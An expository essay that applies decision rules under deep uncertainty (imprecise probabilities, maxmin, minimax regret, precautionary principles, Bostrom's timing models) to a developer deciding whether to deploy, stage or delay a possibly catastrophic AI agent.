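Some industries set limits on risk. Aviation standards can require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies mostly set limits on capabilities instead. Under the safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have adopted, a model that shows a particular dangerous ability in tests must have specified protections. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that researchers still needed to find out whether keeping to such thresholds holds risk to an acceptable level. Murray and colleagues object that a company that doesn't measure risk can't say how much its protections reduce it.

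The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies meet their legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework partly to help with the Code's third draft, which included sections on analysing systemic risks and deciding whether they are acceptable. The final version, published in July 2025, calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but companies may give these as ratings in words, such as "moderate", so they can follow the Code without giving a number for p.

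Safety cases don't require a number either. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, the argument might be that a model can't carry out a cyberattack because it fails at an essential step. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument, and that companies may define the setting too narrowly, leaving out uses that are likely in practice. They suggest combining the two methods, using the safety case to explain why a particular step is unlikely and the risk assessment to estimate how much the total risk depends on that step.

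In May 2025, Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one, as physicists had calculated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. A regulator that required this calculation would also have to specify how to divide the risk into steps, which connections between the steps to consider, and how to average uncertain estimates. Otherwise a company that wanted to deploy could report a probability below 4.2% by choosing a long chain of conditions and a geometric mean, without changing its mind about any step.

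## Using a range of probabilities instead of one number

A developer who has read the surveys and built the event trees may still be unable to say why p should be 3% and not 12%. It could instead keep the whole range from 3% to 12% and use a decision rule that doesn't require picking one number. Interest in this idea owes a lot to a puzzle about coloured balls, in which sensible people make choices that no single set of probabilities can explain.

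### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before one ball is drawn, a player chooses between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
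|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people preferred bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If the first preference reflects probabilities, they must think black is less likely than red, so its probability is below one in three. If the second preference reflects probabilities, they must think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", so the probability of black is above one in three. No single probability for black fits both preferences. A dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, and anyone with definite probabilities would pick the bet they thought more likely to win. People seem to prefer the bets whose odds they know, which are bet 1, with 30 winning balls, and bet 4, with 60.

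The pattern violates the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4. Without the yellow column, the player faces the same choice twice.

Ellsberg wanted to know whether people would stand by their choices after thinking about them, so he gave the problem to leading decision theorists. The economist Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms. Others broke them and were happy to keep doing so. Savage had corrected himself when Allais showed him that his choices were inconsistent, but when Ellsberg tested him, he broke his own axioms and kept his answer. Ellsberg called situations with unknown odds ambiguous. A minority preferred the bets with unknown odds, and he considered that preference no less reasonable.

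The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tried to talk people out of the common choices by adding a coin toss. Option A gives the player bet 1 on heads and bet 4 on tails, while option B gives bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. Someone with the common preferences should apparently prefer option A. But whatever the colour of the ball, each option wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance of $100. Ellsberg replied that the coin turns the problem into a different one, which is fair because the toss cancels out the player's ignorance about the black balls. But it also means that someone who dislikes ambiguity can't judge each bet separately.

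### Rules for choosing with a range

An imprecise probability represents a person's belief by a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the logician George Boole, who in 1854 thought it "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation, as a feeling, could be measured on a numerical scale. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley later developed detailed theories of imprecise probability. Walley's approach starts from the prices at which a person will trade, so the adviser who refused to trade the $1 disaster ticket at prices between 5 and 40 cents has a lower probability of 5% and an upper probability of 40%. A separate survey, also titled *Imprecise Probabilities*, mentions picturing the set as a group of avatars. If each avatar has its own exact probabilities, the person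 needs a decision rule for cases where the avatars disagree.

Suppose the developer's range for p runs from 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, to 12%, the AI experts' 75th percentile. The last column shows what happens if a more worried adviser persuades the developer to raise the top of the range to 50%.

| Act | Expected value at p = 0.38% | At 12% | At 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
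| Deploy | 95.8 | −32 | −450 |
| Stage | 59.5 | 43.2 | −10 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. For a set of probabilities P, the value of an act A is

V(A) = the minimum of EV(A) over all p in P,

and the rule is to choose the act with the highest V. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than Savage's, chooses as though using this rule with some set of probabilities. It accounts for Ellsberg's results. If the probability of black can be anything from zero to two in three, the lowest chance of winning is one in three for bet 1, zero for bet 2, one in three for bet 3 and two in three for bet 4.

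With a range from 0.38% to 12%, maxmin selects staging, whose lowest expected value is 43.2. With the range extended to 50%, it selects delay. The lower end makes no difference in either case because deploying and staging both do worst when p is highest. Maxmin therefore gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation with p set at the upper end. The choice now depends on that upper limit instead of a single estimate, so a developer who couldn't defend 3% as its estimate must defend 12% as its limit. That may be easier, since any limit between 4.2% and 42.9% leads to staging.

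Ellsberg had suggested a less pessimistic rule. Ellsberg observed that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst. His formula combines an act's expected value under the best estimate with its lowest expected value in the range:

ρ × (value at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest value),

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. If the developer's best estimate is 3% and its range goes up to 12%, deploying scores 99ρ − 32 and staging 12.6ρ + 43.2. Deploying wins only if ρ is above about 0.87. The developer could take its doubts about the estimate into account in this way, but it would have to put a number on them.

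Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. With the range up to 12%, it permits deploying, which is best below 4.2%, and staging, which is best in the rest of the range, but not delaying. With the range up to 50%, it permits all three. Levi allowed people to choose among the permitted acts on other grounds, such as security. E-admissibility therefore shows more clearly than maxmin how little a wide range settles, but it is less useful to a developer who wants an answer.

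Another approach, smooth ambiguity, assigns a probability μ to each p in the range and gives extra weight to bad results:

V(A) = the sum of μ(p) × φ(EV(A)) over all p in P,

where φ is a curve that flattens as its input rises. Suppose the developer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.38% or 6%. Deploying has an average expected value of about 65 and staging 56, but deploying might be worth only 34, and a developer with a sufficiently curved φ would stage. The curve makes it possible to be moderately averse to ambiguity. However, someone who can't justify a probability for disaster may find it just as hard to justify probabilities for the possible values of p.

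### Two bets in a row

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets, offered one right after the other. Suppose an adviser's range for p is 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if the agent is disastrous and wins $15 if it is benign. Bet B wins $15 if the agent is disastrous and loses $10 if it is benign. The adviser knows in advance that both bets will be offered and that accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

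The expected value of bet A lies between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B between −$7.50 and $10. An adviser who applies maxmin to each bet separately will reject both and give up the guaranteed $5 from accepting both. E-admissibility also permits rejecting each bet. An adviser with a single probability never rejects both, because bet A is attractive when p is below 60% and bet B when p is above 40%.

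The obvious reply is that the adviser should plan ahead and take both bets. Elga objects that the adviser would then accept bet B only because of having accepted bet A, and the first bet should be irrelevant to someone who values every dollar equally. The philosopher Jake Chandler answers that Elga hasn't justified such a strict principle, and that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker one. The planning reply seems good enough for maxmin. An adviser who already holds bet A has a reason to want bet B, because each bet wins exactly when the other loses. But the adviser must then remember every earlier commitment that might offset the present one.

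### When evidence widens the range

New evidence can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the developer is confident that p is 3%, and its engineers run a test that may raise an alarm. They know only that the chance of an alarm is somewhere between 10% and 90% if the agent is disastrous, and somewhere in the same range if it is benign, with no connection between the two chances.

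If the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disaster by a factor between one ninth and nine, so p could be anywhere from 0.34% to 22%. If it doesn't sound, the range is the same. Under maxmin, the developer would choose to deploy if deciding before the test, but to stage if deciding after it, whatever the result.

Defenders can say that the wider range is accurate, since the developer now has a result and no idea what it means. A Bayesian could keep p at 3% by treating the two alarm rates symmetrically, but that requires the kind of indifference that caused trouble earlier. The change of decision is harder to defend. Before the test, deploying whatever happens has an expected value of 67 for every possible pair of alarm rates, while deploying unless the alarm sounds could be worth as little as 35. Maxmin therefore favours the first plan, but the developer can already foresee that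 it will abandon that plan if it applies maxmin again after the test. The developer might even pay to avoid seeing a free test result.

### Whether maxmin is really cautious

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote two posts against maxmin. In the first, he showed that a Bayesian can imitate maxmin if her beliefs are strange enough, such as certainty that nature will always resolve ambiguity against her. The second, *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that imitating such a person is a bad idea.

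Soares imagines two boxes with two drawers each. The player doesn't know which box is on the table and has to choose a drawer.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average: gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average: gain $5) | Gain $10 |

Most people would choose drawer B for its small, certain gain. If the ambiguity is about the box, maxmin selects drawer A, because its lowest average is $3 and drawer B's is $2. The player then loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Maxmin doesn't prevent this because it considers the worst case for which box it is, but only the average for what the drawer contains.

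The example shows that maxmin can fail to protect people from ruin. But a Bayesian who valued every dollar equally would also choose drawer A if box 1 had a probability above five in six. Soares thinks caution belongs in the values, so someone who would suffer badly from losing $1,000 should give that loss a large negative value. Maximizing expected value will then lead them to avoid it. Someone who uses maxmin can also assign the loss a large negative value. The developer's table already gives disaster a value of −1000, so a range for p adds caution only about the probability.

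Another of Soares's examples is a tennis match that has finished. A spectator who hasn't heard the result might reason that the right credence in a player's victory is either 0% or 100%, and that nobody knows which. With that range, a spectator following maxmin would refuse a bet at a billion to one on either player. A developer could make the same mistake by reasoning that the agent's character is already settled, so p is "really" 0% or 100%. Maxmin would then always select delay, and would amount to comparing acts by their worst outcomes without using any probabilities. To avoid this, the range has to include the probabilities that the evidence supports and exclude those that someone who knew the answer would have.

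Soares also objects that people who use maxmin must always act defensively, however favourable events turn out to be. He concedes that the rule may be a useful habit for humans, who tend to be overconfident and seldom know what things are worth to them.

### When no act comes out ahead

A wide enough range of probabilities gives a decision maker no guidance. The philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed this problem, which she called cluelessness, in 2016. Some unforeseeable effects give no reason for or against an act, such as the chance that helping someone across the road changes which children people later have. Greaves was more worried about cases with serious considerations on both sides and no way of weighing them. For example, a charity that saves children's lives may make the future population larger or smaller, and donors may not know which, or whether a larger population would be good.

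In 2021 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied the maximality rule to this problem. The rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. If the indirect effects of giving are large enough and hard enough to predict, the rule permits giving to a charity that seems far less effective than another, because it has the higher expected value under some reasonable probabilities. Mogensen concluded that we lack a convincing decision theory that takes the distant future seriously without understating how uncertain it is.

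On the deployment table, a range from 0.38% to 50% leaves all three acts permissible. Maximality can permit more acts than E-admissibility. If the range extends to 60%, for example, maximality also permits the small pilot, which is worth 20 with a benign agent and −40 with a disastrous one. The pilot beats delay when p is below a third, staging when p is above a half, and deploying when p is above about 7.7%. No act beats it at every p in the range, so maximality permits it even though it is not the best act at any p, as E-admissibility requires.

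This is different from a tie between deploying and delaying, where one extra unit of benefit from deploying would make it the better choice. With a range up to 50%, raising the benefit of deployment from 100 to 101 does not decide between them, because delaying is still better by hundreds of units at the upper end.

Critics object that the maximality rule would leave people without rational guidance in many ordinary choices. People can't weigh all the consequences of having a child, for example, but few conclude that they can't reason about whether to have one. Some also suggest judging whole collections of acts together, so that one act can offset another's possible harms, as in Elga's pair of bets. These replies make cluelessness less common but can't remove it where the range of probabilities is wide.

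A larger disaster can make the developer less clueless. If the loss is 1,000,000, as before, and staging still limits the damage, deploying is worse than staging at every probability from 0.38% to 50%, so only staging and delay remain permissible.

### Learning when the truth is not on the list

Bayesian learning theory usually assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, drops that assumption. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, points out that the world contains the learner itself and may contain agents more complex than the learner. No hypothesis that the learner can compute will describe such a world completely. The learner might still discover a regularity, such as that every second digit in a sequence is 0.

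Each hypothesis in the theory is therefore a set of probability distributions that share a regularity but can differ in every other way. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction, uses closed and convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. The learner picks the plan with the best guaranteed result, as if an opponent nicknamed Murphy chose the worst distribution in the set. This approach suits an assessor who can't predict a superhuman agent's moves but knows some limits on them.

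The theory also removes the inconsistency in the alarm example. Diffractor and Vanessa explain how with a game in which a player sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the player earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, the player earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever they say. If it lands heads, they earn 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The player has no probabilities for which environment they are in.

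Always saying "tails" guarantees an average of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the player considers only what can happen next, the two answers look equally good, because either might earn 0. The player can fix this by still counting what the plan would have earned had the coin landed tails, which adds 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts included, "tails" is again the better answer. The same method would stop the developer from abandoning its plan after an alarm it can't interpret.

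Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove when a learner of this kind can succeed. The learner makes T decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. A model M gives each action a set of distributions over what the learner might observe, and nature may pick from the set differently each time, even in response to earlier decisions. Let V(M) be the highest average reward that a single action can guarantee if M is true. The learner's regret is

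T × V(M) − the expected total reward,

for the worst behaviour that M allows. A problem counts as learnable if some algorithm keeps regret growing no faster than T^q for some q below 1, so that the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. If regret grew like the square root of T, 10,000 decisions would produce a total shortfall of around 100, or 0.01 per decision.

The central result links learnability to the shortfall a learner may still have among models that its observations hardly distinguish. The problem is learnable if this shortfall shrinks quickly enough as the models become harder to tell apart, and if the learner can estimate well enough. If the shortfall shrinks more slowly than any power of the difference between the models, no algorithm can learn. For the estimates, Appel and Kosoy use a simulated prediction market with one bettor for each model. Prices can't stay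 inaccurate for long, because a bettor with a true model would keep winning money from them and the total amount of money is fixed.

This partly answers Soares. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on every model will also do well when its environment isn't hostile, earning at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. It doesn't have to stay defensive forever, provided one of its models describes the favourable regularity.

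The theorems help the developer less. They concern long runs of decisions, and the algorithms behind them are not computationally efficient. They also require at least one model whose sets include the truth, though it need not describe the truth exactly. If one release could ruin every later round, a true model would have to allow for ruin in any round, whatever the learner did. The guaranteed reward would then be no better than ruin, so a learner could have low regret and still end in ruin.

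*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies sets of probabilities to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it exactly. Some of its hypotheses stop making predictions partway through, so their probabilities for what comes next add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

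When a hypothesis's probabilities add up to less than 1, Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting the missing probability as ignorance. If a hypothesis gives a 50% chance of a reward of 1 and a 30% chance of 0, the other 20% could belong to either, so the expected reward lies between 0.5 and 0.7. They take the lowest value, as in maxmin. They prove that when rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives exactly AIXI's usual value, which treats the missing probability as the chance of death, because the worst continuation and death both earn nothing. They also show that, under some conditions, a computer can approximate the worst-case value from below but may not be able to do the same for the value under the death interpretation. They don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

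Treating the missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can keep taking a safe action that gives a reward of 1 each time, or a perilous one that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by a half, and each later weight is half the previous one. If the missing probability means death, the safe policy is worth 1 and the perilous one two thirds. If it means ignorance, the perilous policy is worth four thirds, because the smallest possible reward in the example is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. An agent that assumes the worst would then take the perilous action, because death is not among the outcomes it considers.

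## Choosing by the worst case or by regret

A developer who can't defend even a range of values for p can compare the outcomes of each act. Around 1950, Abraham Wald, Leonard Savage and the economist Leonid Hurwicz each proposed a rule for choosing without assigning probabilities to the states. The rules don't all select the same act in the deployment table, and the choice under Wald's rule, the most cautious of the three, changes if delay can also end badly.

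### Rules without probabilities

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report a near consensus among decision theorists that people should discard any dominated act. An act is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. No act in the deployment table dominates another, because deploying is best with a benign agent, followed by staging and then delay, and the order is reversed with a disastrous one.

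Wald's rule, maximin, selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1000 for deploying, −80 for staging and 0 for delay, so maximin selects delay. The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether a disaster is ten or ten thousand times as bad as a success is good. But the choice doesn't depend on how good the other outcomes are. If staging earned 60,000 with a benign agent and lost 1 with a disastrous one, maximin would still select delay.

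Hurwicz proposed a compromise that considers the best outcome as well:

H(A) = α × (worst outcome of A) + (1 − α) × (best outcome of A),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures pessimism. At α = 1 the rule is the same as maximin. On the deployment table, deploying scores 100 − 1100α, staging 60 − 140α and delay 0. These are the formulas for expected value with α in place of p, so the choice changes at the same two points, 4.2% and 42.9%. A developer who couldn't justify a p of 3% would now have to justify an α of 3%. That may be even harder, because α describes an attitude, and no evidence about the agent bears on it.

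α and p do not always match. Suppose the developer could build a defensive system worth 50 if the agent proves disastrous and −10 if it proves benign. Hurwicz's rule would apply α to the benign state for this act and to the disastrous state for deploying, so no single p can match it. With three or more states, the rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst.

Savage thought Wald's rule too pessimistic, and in a 1951 review of Wald's book he suggested comparing regrets instead. The regret of an act in a given state is how far it falls short of the best act in that state:

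R(A, S) = (highest value that any act achieves in S) − v(A, S).

Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| Act | Regret if benign | Regret if disastrous | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Stage | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Delay | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The minimax regret rule selects staging. Unlike maximin, it depends on how large the differences between outcomes are. If staging a disastrous agent lost 110 instead of 80, the rule would select delay.

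Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts all three rules as conservative, at least in certain settings, but they can disagree about which act is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, whether the lake will recover by itself, or whether it will die anyway. If the lake's death is worth −12 and the harm to animals −5, the outcomes are:

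| Act | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Minimax regret selects the treatment, and maximin selects doing nothing. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, here a dead lake and poisoned animals. Chisholm and Clarke, who defended minimax regret in 1993, thought a precautionary rule should also weigh the benefits people forgo.

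### How removing an option changes the choice

Suppose a new law forbids wide release, so the developer can only stage the release or delay it. The agent is the same, but the best available result if it is benign falls from 100 to 60.

| Act | Regret if benign | Regret if disastrous | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stage | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Delay | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret now selects delay, although the law removed an option that the developer was not going to take. This is called menu dependence, and critics consider it irrational. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because they score each act without reference to the alternatives.

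Menu dependence also makes the rule easy to manipulate. An adviser who wanted staging could propose a reckless kind of release that the law doesn't cover, worth 90 with a benign agent and −1,000,000 with a disastrous one. Nobody would accept the proposal, but listing it would raise the largest regret of delay to 90 and make staging the choice again.

Defenders can answer that regret compares a choice with the best option available, so missing a benefit that was never possible is not a loss. This is a reasonable way to judge a single decision. It is less attractive for a developer whose options depend on lawmakers, because a ban on the riskiest option would change which of the two safer ones the developer chooses.

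### When more data won't help

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for minimax regret, particularly in problems that more data of the same kind cannot solve. Dominitz and Manski give the example of an American election poll from May 2024. Among those who responded, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, but the response rate was under 1.4%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

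Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond resemble those who do. A Bayesian could instead assign probabilities to the ways in which they might differ. Dominitz and Manski think both approaches often require more certainty than anyone can justify. Minimax regret requires neither assumption. If forecasts are judged by squared error, the rule selects the middle of the possible range, about 50%, because that forecast cannot be wrong by more than about 49 points.

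Maximin would select the same forecast, because a perfect forecast has no loss whatever Trump's true support is. The two rules differ when more can be gained in some states than in others, as when the agent is benign. Maximin then ignores the 100 that the developer gives up by delaying, while minimax regret counts all of it. Minimax regret appeals to Manski because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one.

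A developer who has observed only weaker systems has a similar gap in its data. More observations of those systems can't show how a superhuman agent would behave unless the developer assumes the two are alike. Dominitz and Manski mention a comparable difficulty in climate science, where several models fit the only available climate history about equally well. Manski and two colleagues have proposed using minimax regret to choose policies that take all the leading models into account.

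Dominitz and Manski do not apply the rule to AI catastrophe, and they say that decision theory does not make any of these rules more intelligent than the others. Their paper mainly argues that current AI methods won't fill gaps in data better than people do. They also stress that the choice depends heavily on which states the decision maker considers. If the developer removes the disastrous column, deploying dominates both alternatives. A single far-fetched column can also determine what maximin selects. Someone still has to judge which states are realistic, even without assigning them probabilities.

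### When to act on the worst case

The precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry", has many versions. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Some philosophers have tried to make the principle precise with maximin, but maximin is far too cautious for everyday use, so they have also had to specify when it applies.

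Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks what regulators should do under Knightian uncertainty, which he suggests AI may involve. Sometimes they don't need probabilities. A regulation that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. But this kind of break-even analysis doesn't help if a technology's possible harms range from nothing to human extinction and its possible benefits are also enormous.

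For harder cases, Sunstein considers conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin. The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner built a restricted precautionary principle from them. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004), Gardiner argued that climate change plausibly meets Rawls's three conditions, and in 2006 he added a fourth. A superhuman agent meets some of these conditions better than others.

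*Nobody has reliable probabilities.* Gardiner thought this was true of abrupt climate change. It is largely true of a superhuman agent too, since published estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred and nobody can check which is right. Sunstein cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who doubted that anyone would act on a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. But a developer can know something about the probability of catastrophe without knowing it exactly. If it can defend 12% as an upper limit, it doesn't have to choose by outcomes alone, and under the maxmin rule for ranges it would stage the release.

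*The decision maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.* For climate change, Gardiner pointed to estimates that stabilising emissions would cost only 2% of world production. This condition is the hardest to meet in the case of a superhuman agent, because the people who want to build such agents expect them to cure diseases and make everyone much richer. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who believes this about human extinction can accept the condition even if the gains would be huge. But to be consistent, they would also have to refuse every other gain that carried a realistic risk of extinction, however small, and few people do.

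Gardiner's principle requires that *the acts that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes*. A loss of 1,000 from deploying probably qualifies. A loss of 80 from staging is harder to call unacceptable, since it is smaller than the gain from deploying a benign agent. The principle therefore gives the developer a reason not to deploy, but not a reason to prefer delay to staging. If staging could also lose 1,000, the principle would give a reason to prefer delay.

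*The outcomes are realistic.* Gardiner added this condition to exclude far-fetched threats. Survey answers show that many specialists consider an AI catastrophe credible. But calling an outcome realistic seems to require some idea of its probability, and the first condition is met only when nobody has one. The philosopher David Resnik would avoid this problem by judging a threat's plausibility from the arguments for it, asking for instance whether they are coherent and whether there are precedents. Even a very improbable threat can then be plausible. The threat from a superhuman agent is better supported by argument than by precedent.

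The conditions also limit the principle's use elsewhere. Stephen Clarke, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that they hold in far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution usually have in mind. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that the principle captures people's intuitions even about environmental cases, and recommends looking at the precautions used in navigation instead. Gardiner replies to critics of precaution in general that they are often disputing whether the conditions hold in a particular case, which is not an objection to the principle itself.

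### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in 1975. He imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago but must fly there to take it. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, which is worse than keeping the dull job, so under maximin, the New Yorker should stay. Harsanyi thought it irrational to base the decision on a very unlikely accident, and he recommended maximising expected utility using the best probabilities available.

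Maximin restricted by Rawls's conditions doesn't apply to this example, because the chance of a crash is well known and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. But this reply defends only the first of two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes that *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes, which is that people can't assign precise probabilities and should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the odds are known. Someone who accepts the second reason might still give the crash extra weight, though hardly enough to refuse the flight.

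Harsanyi's objection raises a problem that the conditions don't solve. Suppose safety research lowers the developer's best guess of p from 10% to one in a million. The developer may distrust both figures, but the research should surely have some bearing on the choice. Under maximin it has none as long as a disaster remains realistic. If the developer decides that a disaster is no longer realistic, the second column disappears and maximin switches from delay to immediate deployment. A small change of opinion about what is realistic can therefore matter more than a 100,000-fold fall in the apparent risk. Minimax regret has the same defect, except that it switches from staging to immediate deployment.

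### When delay can also end in disaster

Maximin selects delay because it assumes that delay has a guaranteed value of zero. Cowen's argument for going ahead already put that assumption in doubt. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, an essay critical of the precautionary principle, accepts that it is sensible to buy smoke alarms and insurance against unlikely losses. But people who buy insurance know roughly what it costs. Sunstein warns that removing a worst case may impose large costs and risks, destroy large benefits or create new dangers that are just as uncertain.

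The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this is true of delaying AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without it. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

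(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be one in three.

Waiting may be better than launching at once, because safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's next model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

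(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Someone who starts with a risk of 50% should wait just over nine years, and someone who starts with 10% should launch immediately. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is 3.4%, but a starting risk of 50% falls to that level in less than four years. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because people keep dying while the risk hardly changes.

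In more elaborate versions, the best choice is often to pause for a few months or years after the system exists but before full deployment, since researchers could learn most quickly from the real system. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. For example, development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or a temporary halt might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

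In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as arguing for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The most important objection is that Bostrom's models consider only people who are already alive, so the loss of all future generations does not make extinction count as any worse. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. In his introduction to the online version, he explains that he had planned to include an analysis focused on existential risk but set it aside because the text was already so long. In 2003 he had shown that from an impersonal point of view, which includes future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

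The limit of 97% also depends on valuing a 1,400-year life at 35 times a 40-year one. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and allowing for this lengthens his recommended delays somewhat. Progress in ordinary medicine could lengthen them more. He grants that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people could foresee the rate of age-related decline falling by 90% within five years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

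These objections weaken the case for a quick launch without making delay free. Bostrom's calculation uses probabilities, but the possible losses he describes also belong in a table without them. Suppose that delay has a bad outcome in the benign column, because a benign agent would have prevented some other catastrophe. The worst outcomes might then be:

| Assumption | Deploy | Stage | Delay | Maximin selects |
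|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Delay loses nothing | −1000 | −80 | 0 | Delay |
| Delay can lose 200 | −1000 | −80 | −200 | Stage |
| Delay can lose 2,000 | −1000 | −80 | −2000 | Stage |
| Delay can lose 2,000 and staging fails to limit the damage | −1000 | −1000 | −2000 | Deploy |

In the last row, deploying and staging have equally bad worst outcomes, but deploying does better with a benign agent, so it dominates staging. Maximin, which seemed the most cautious rule, now recommends immediate release. Under maximin, delay is ruled out as soon as its possible loss exceeds 80, even if that loss is far less likely than a disastrous agent.

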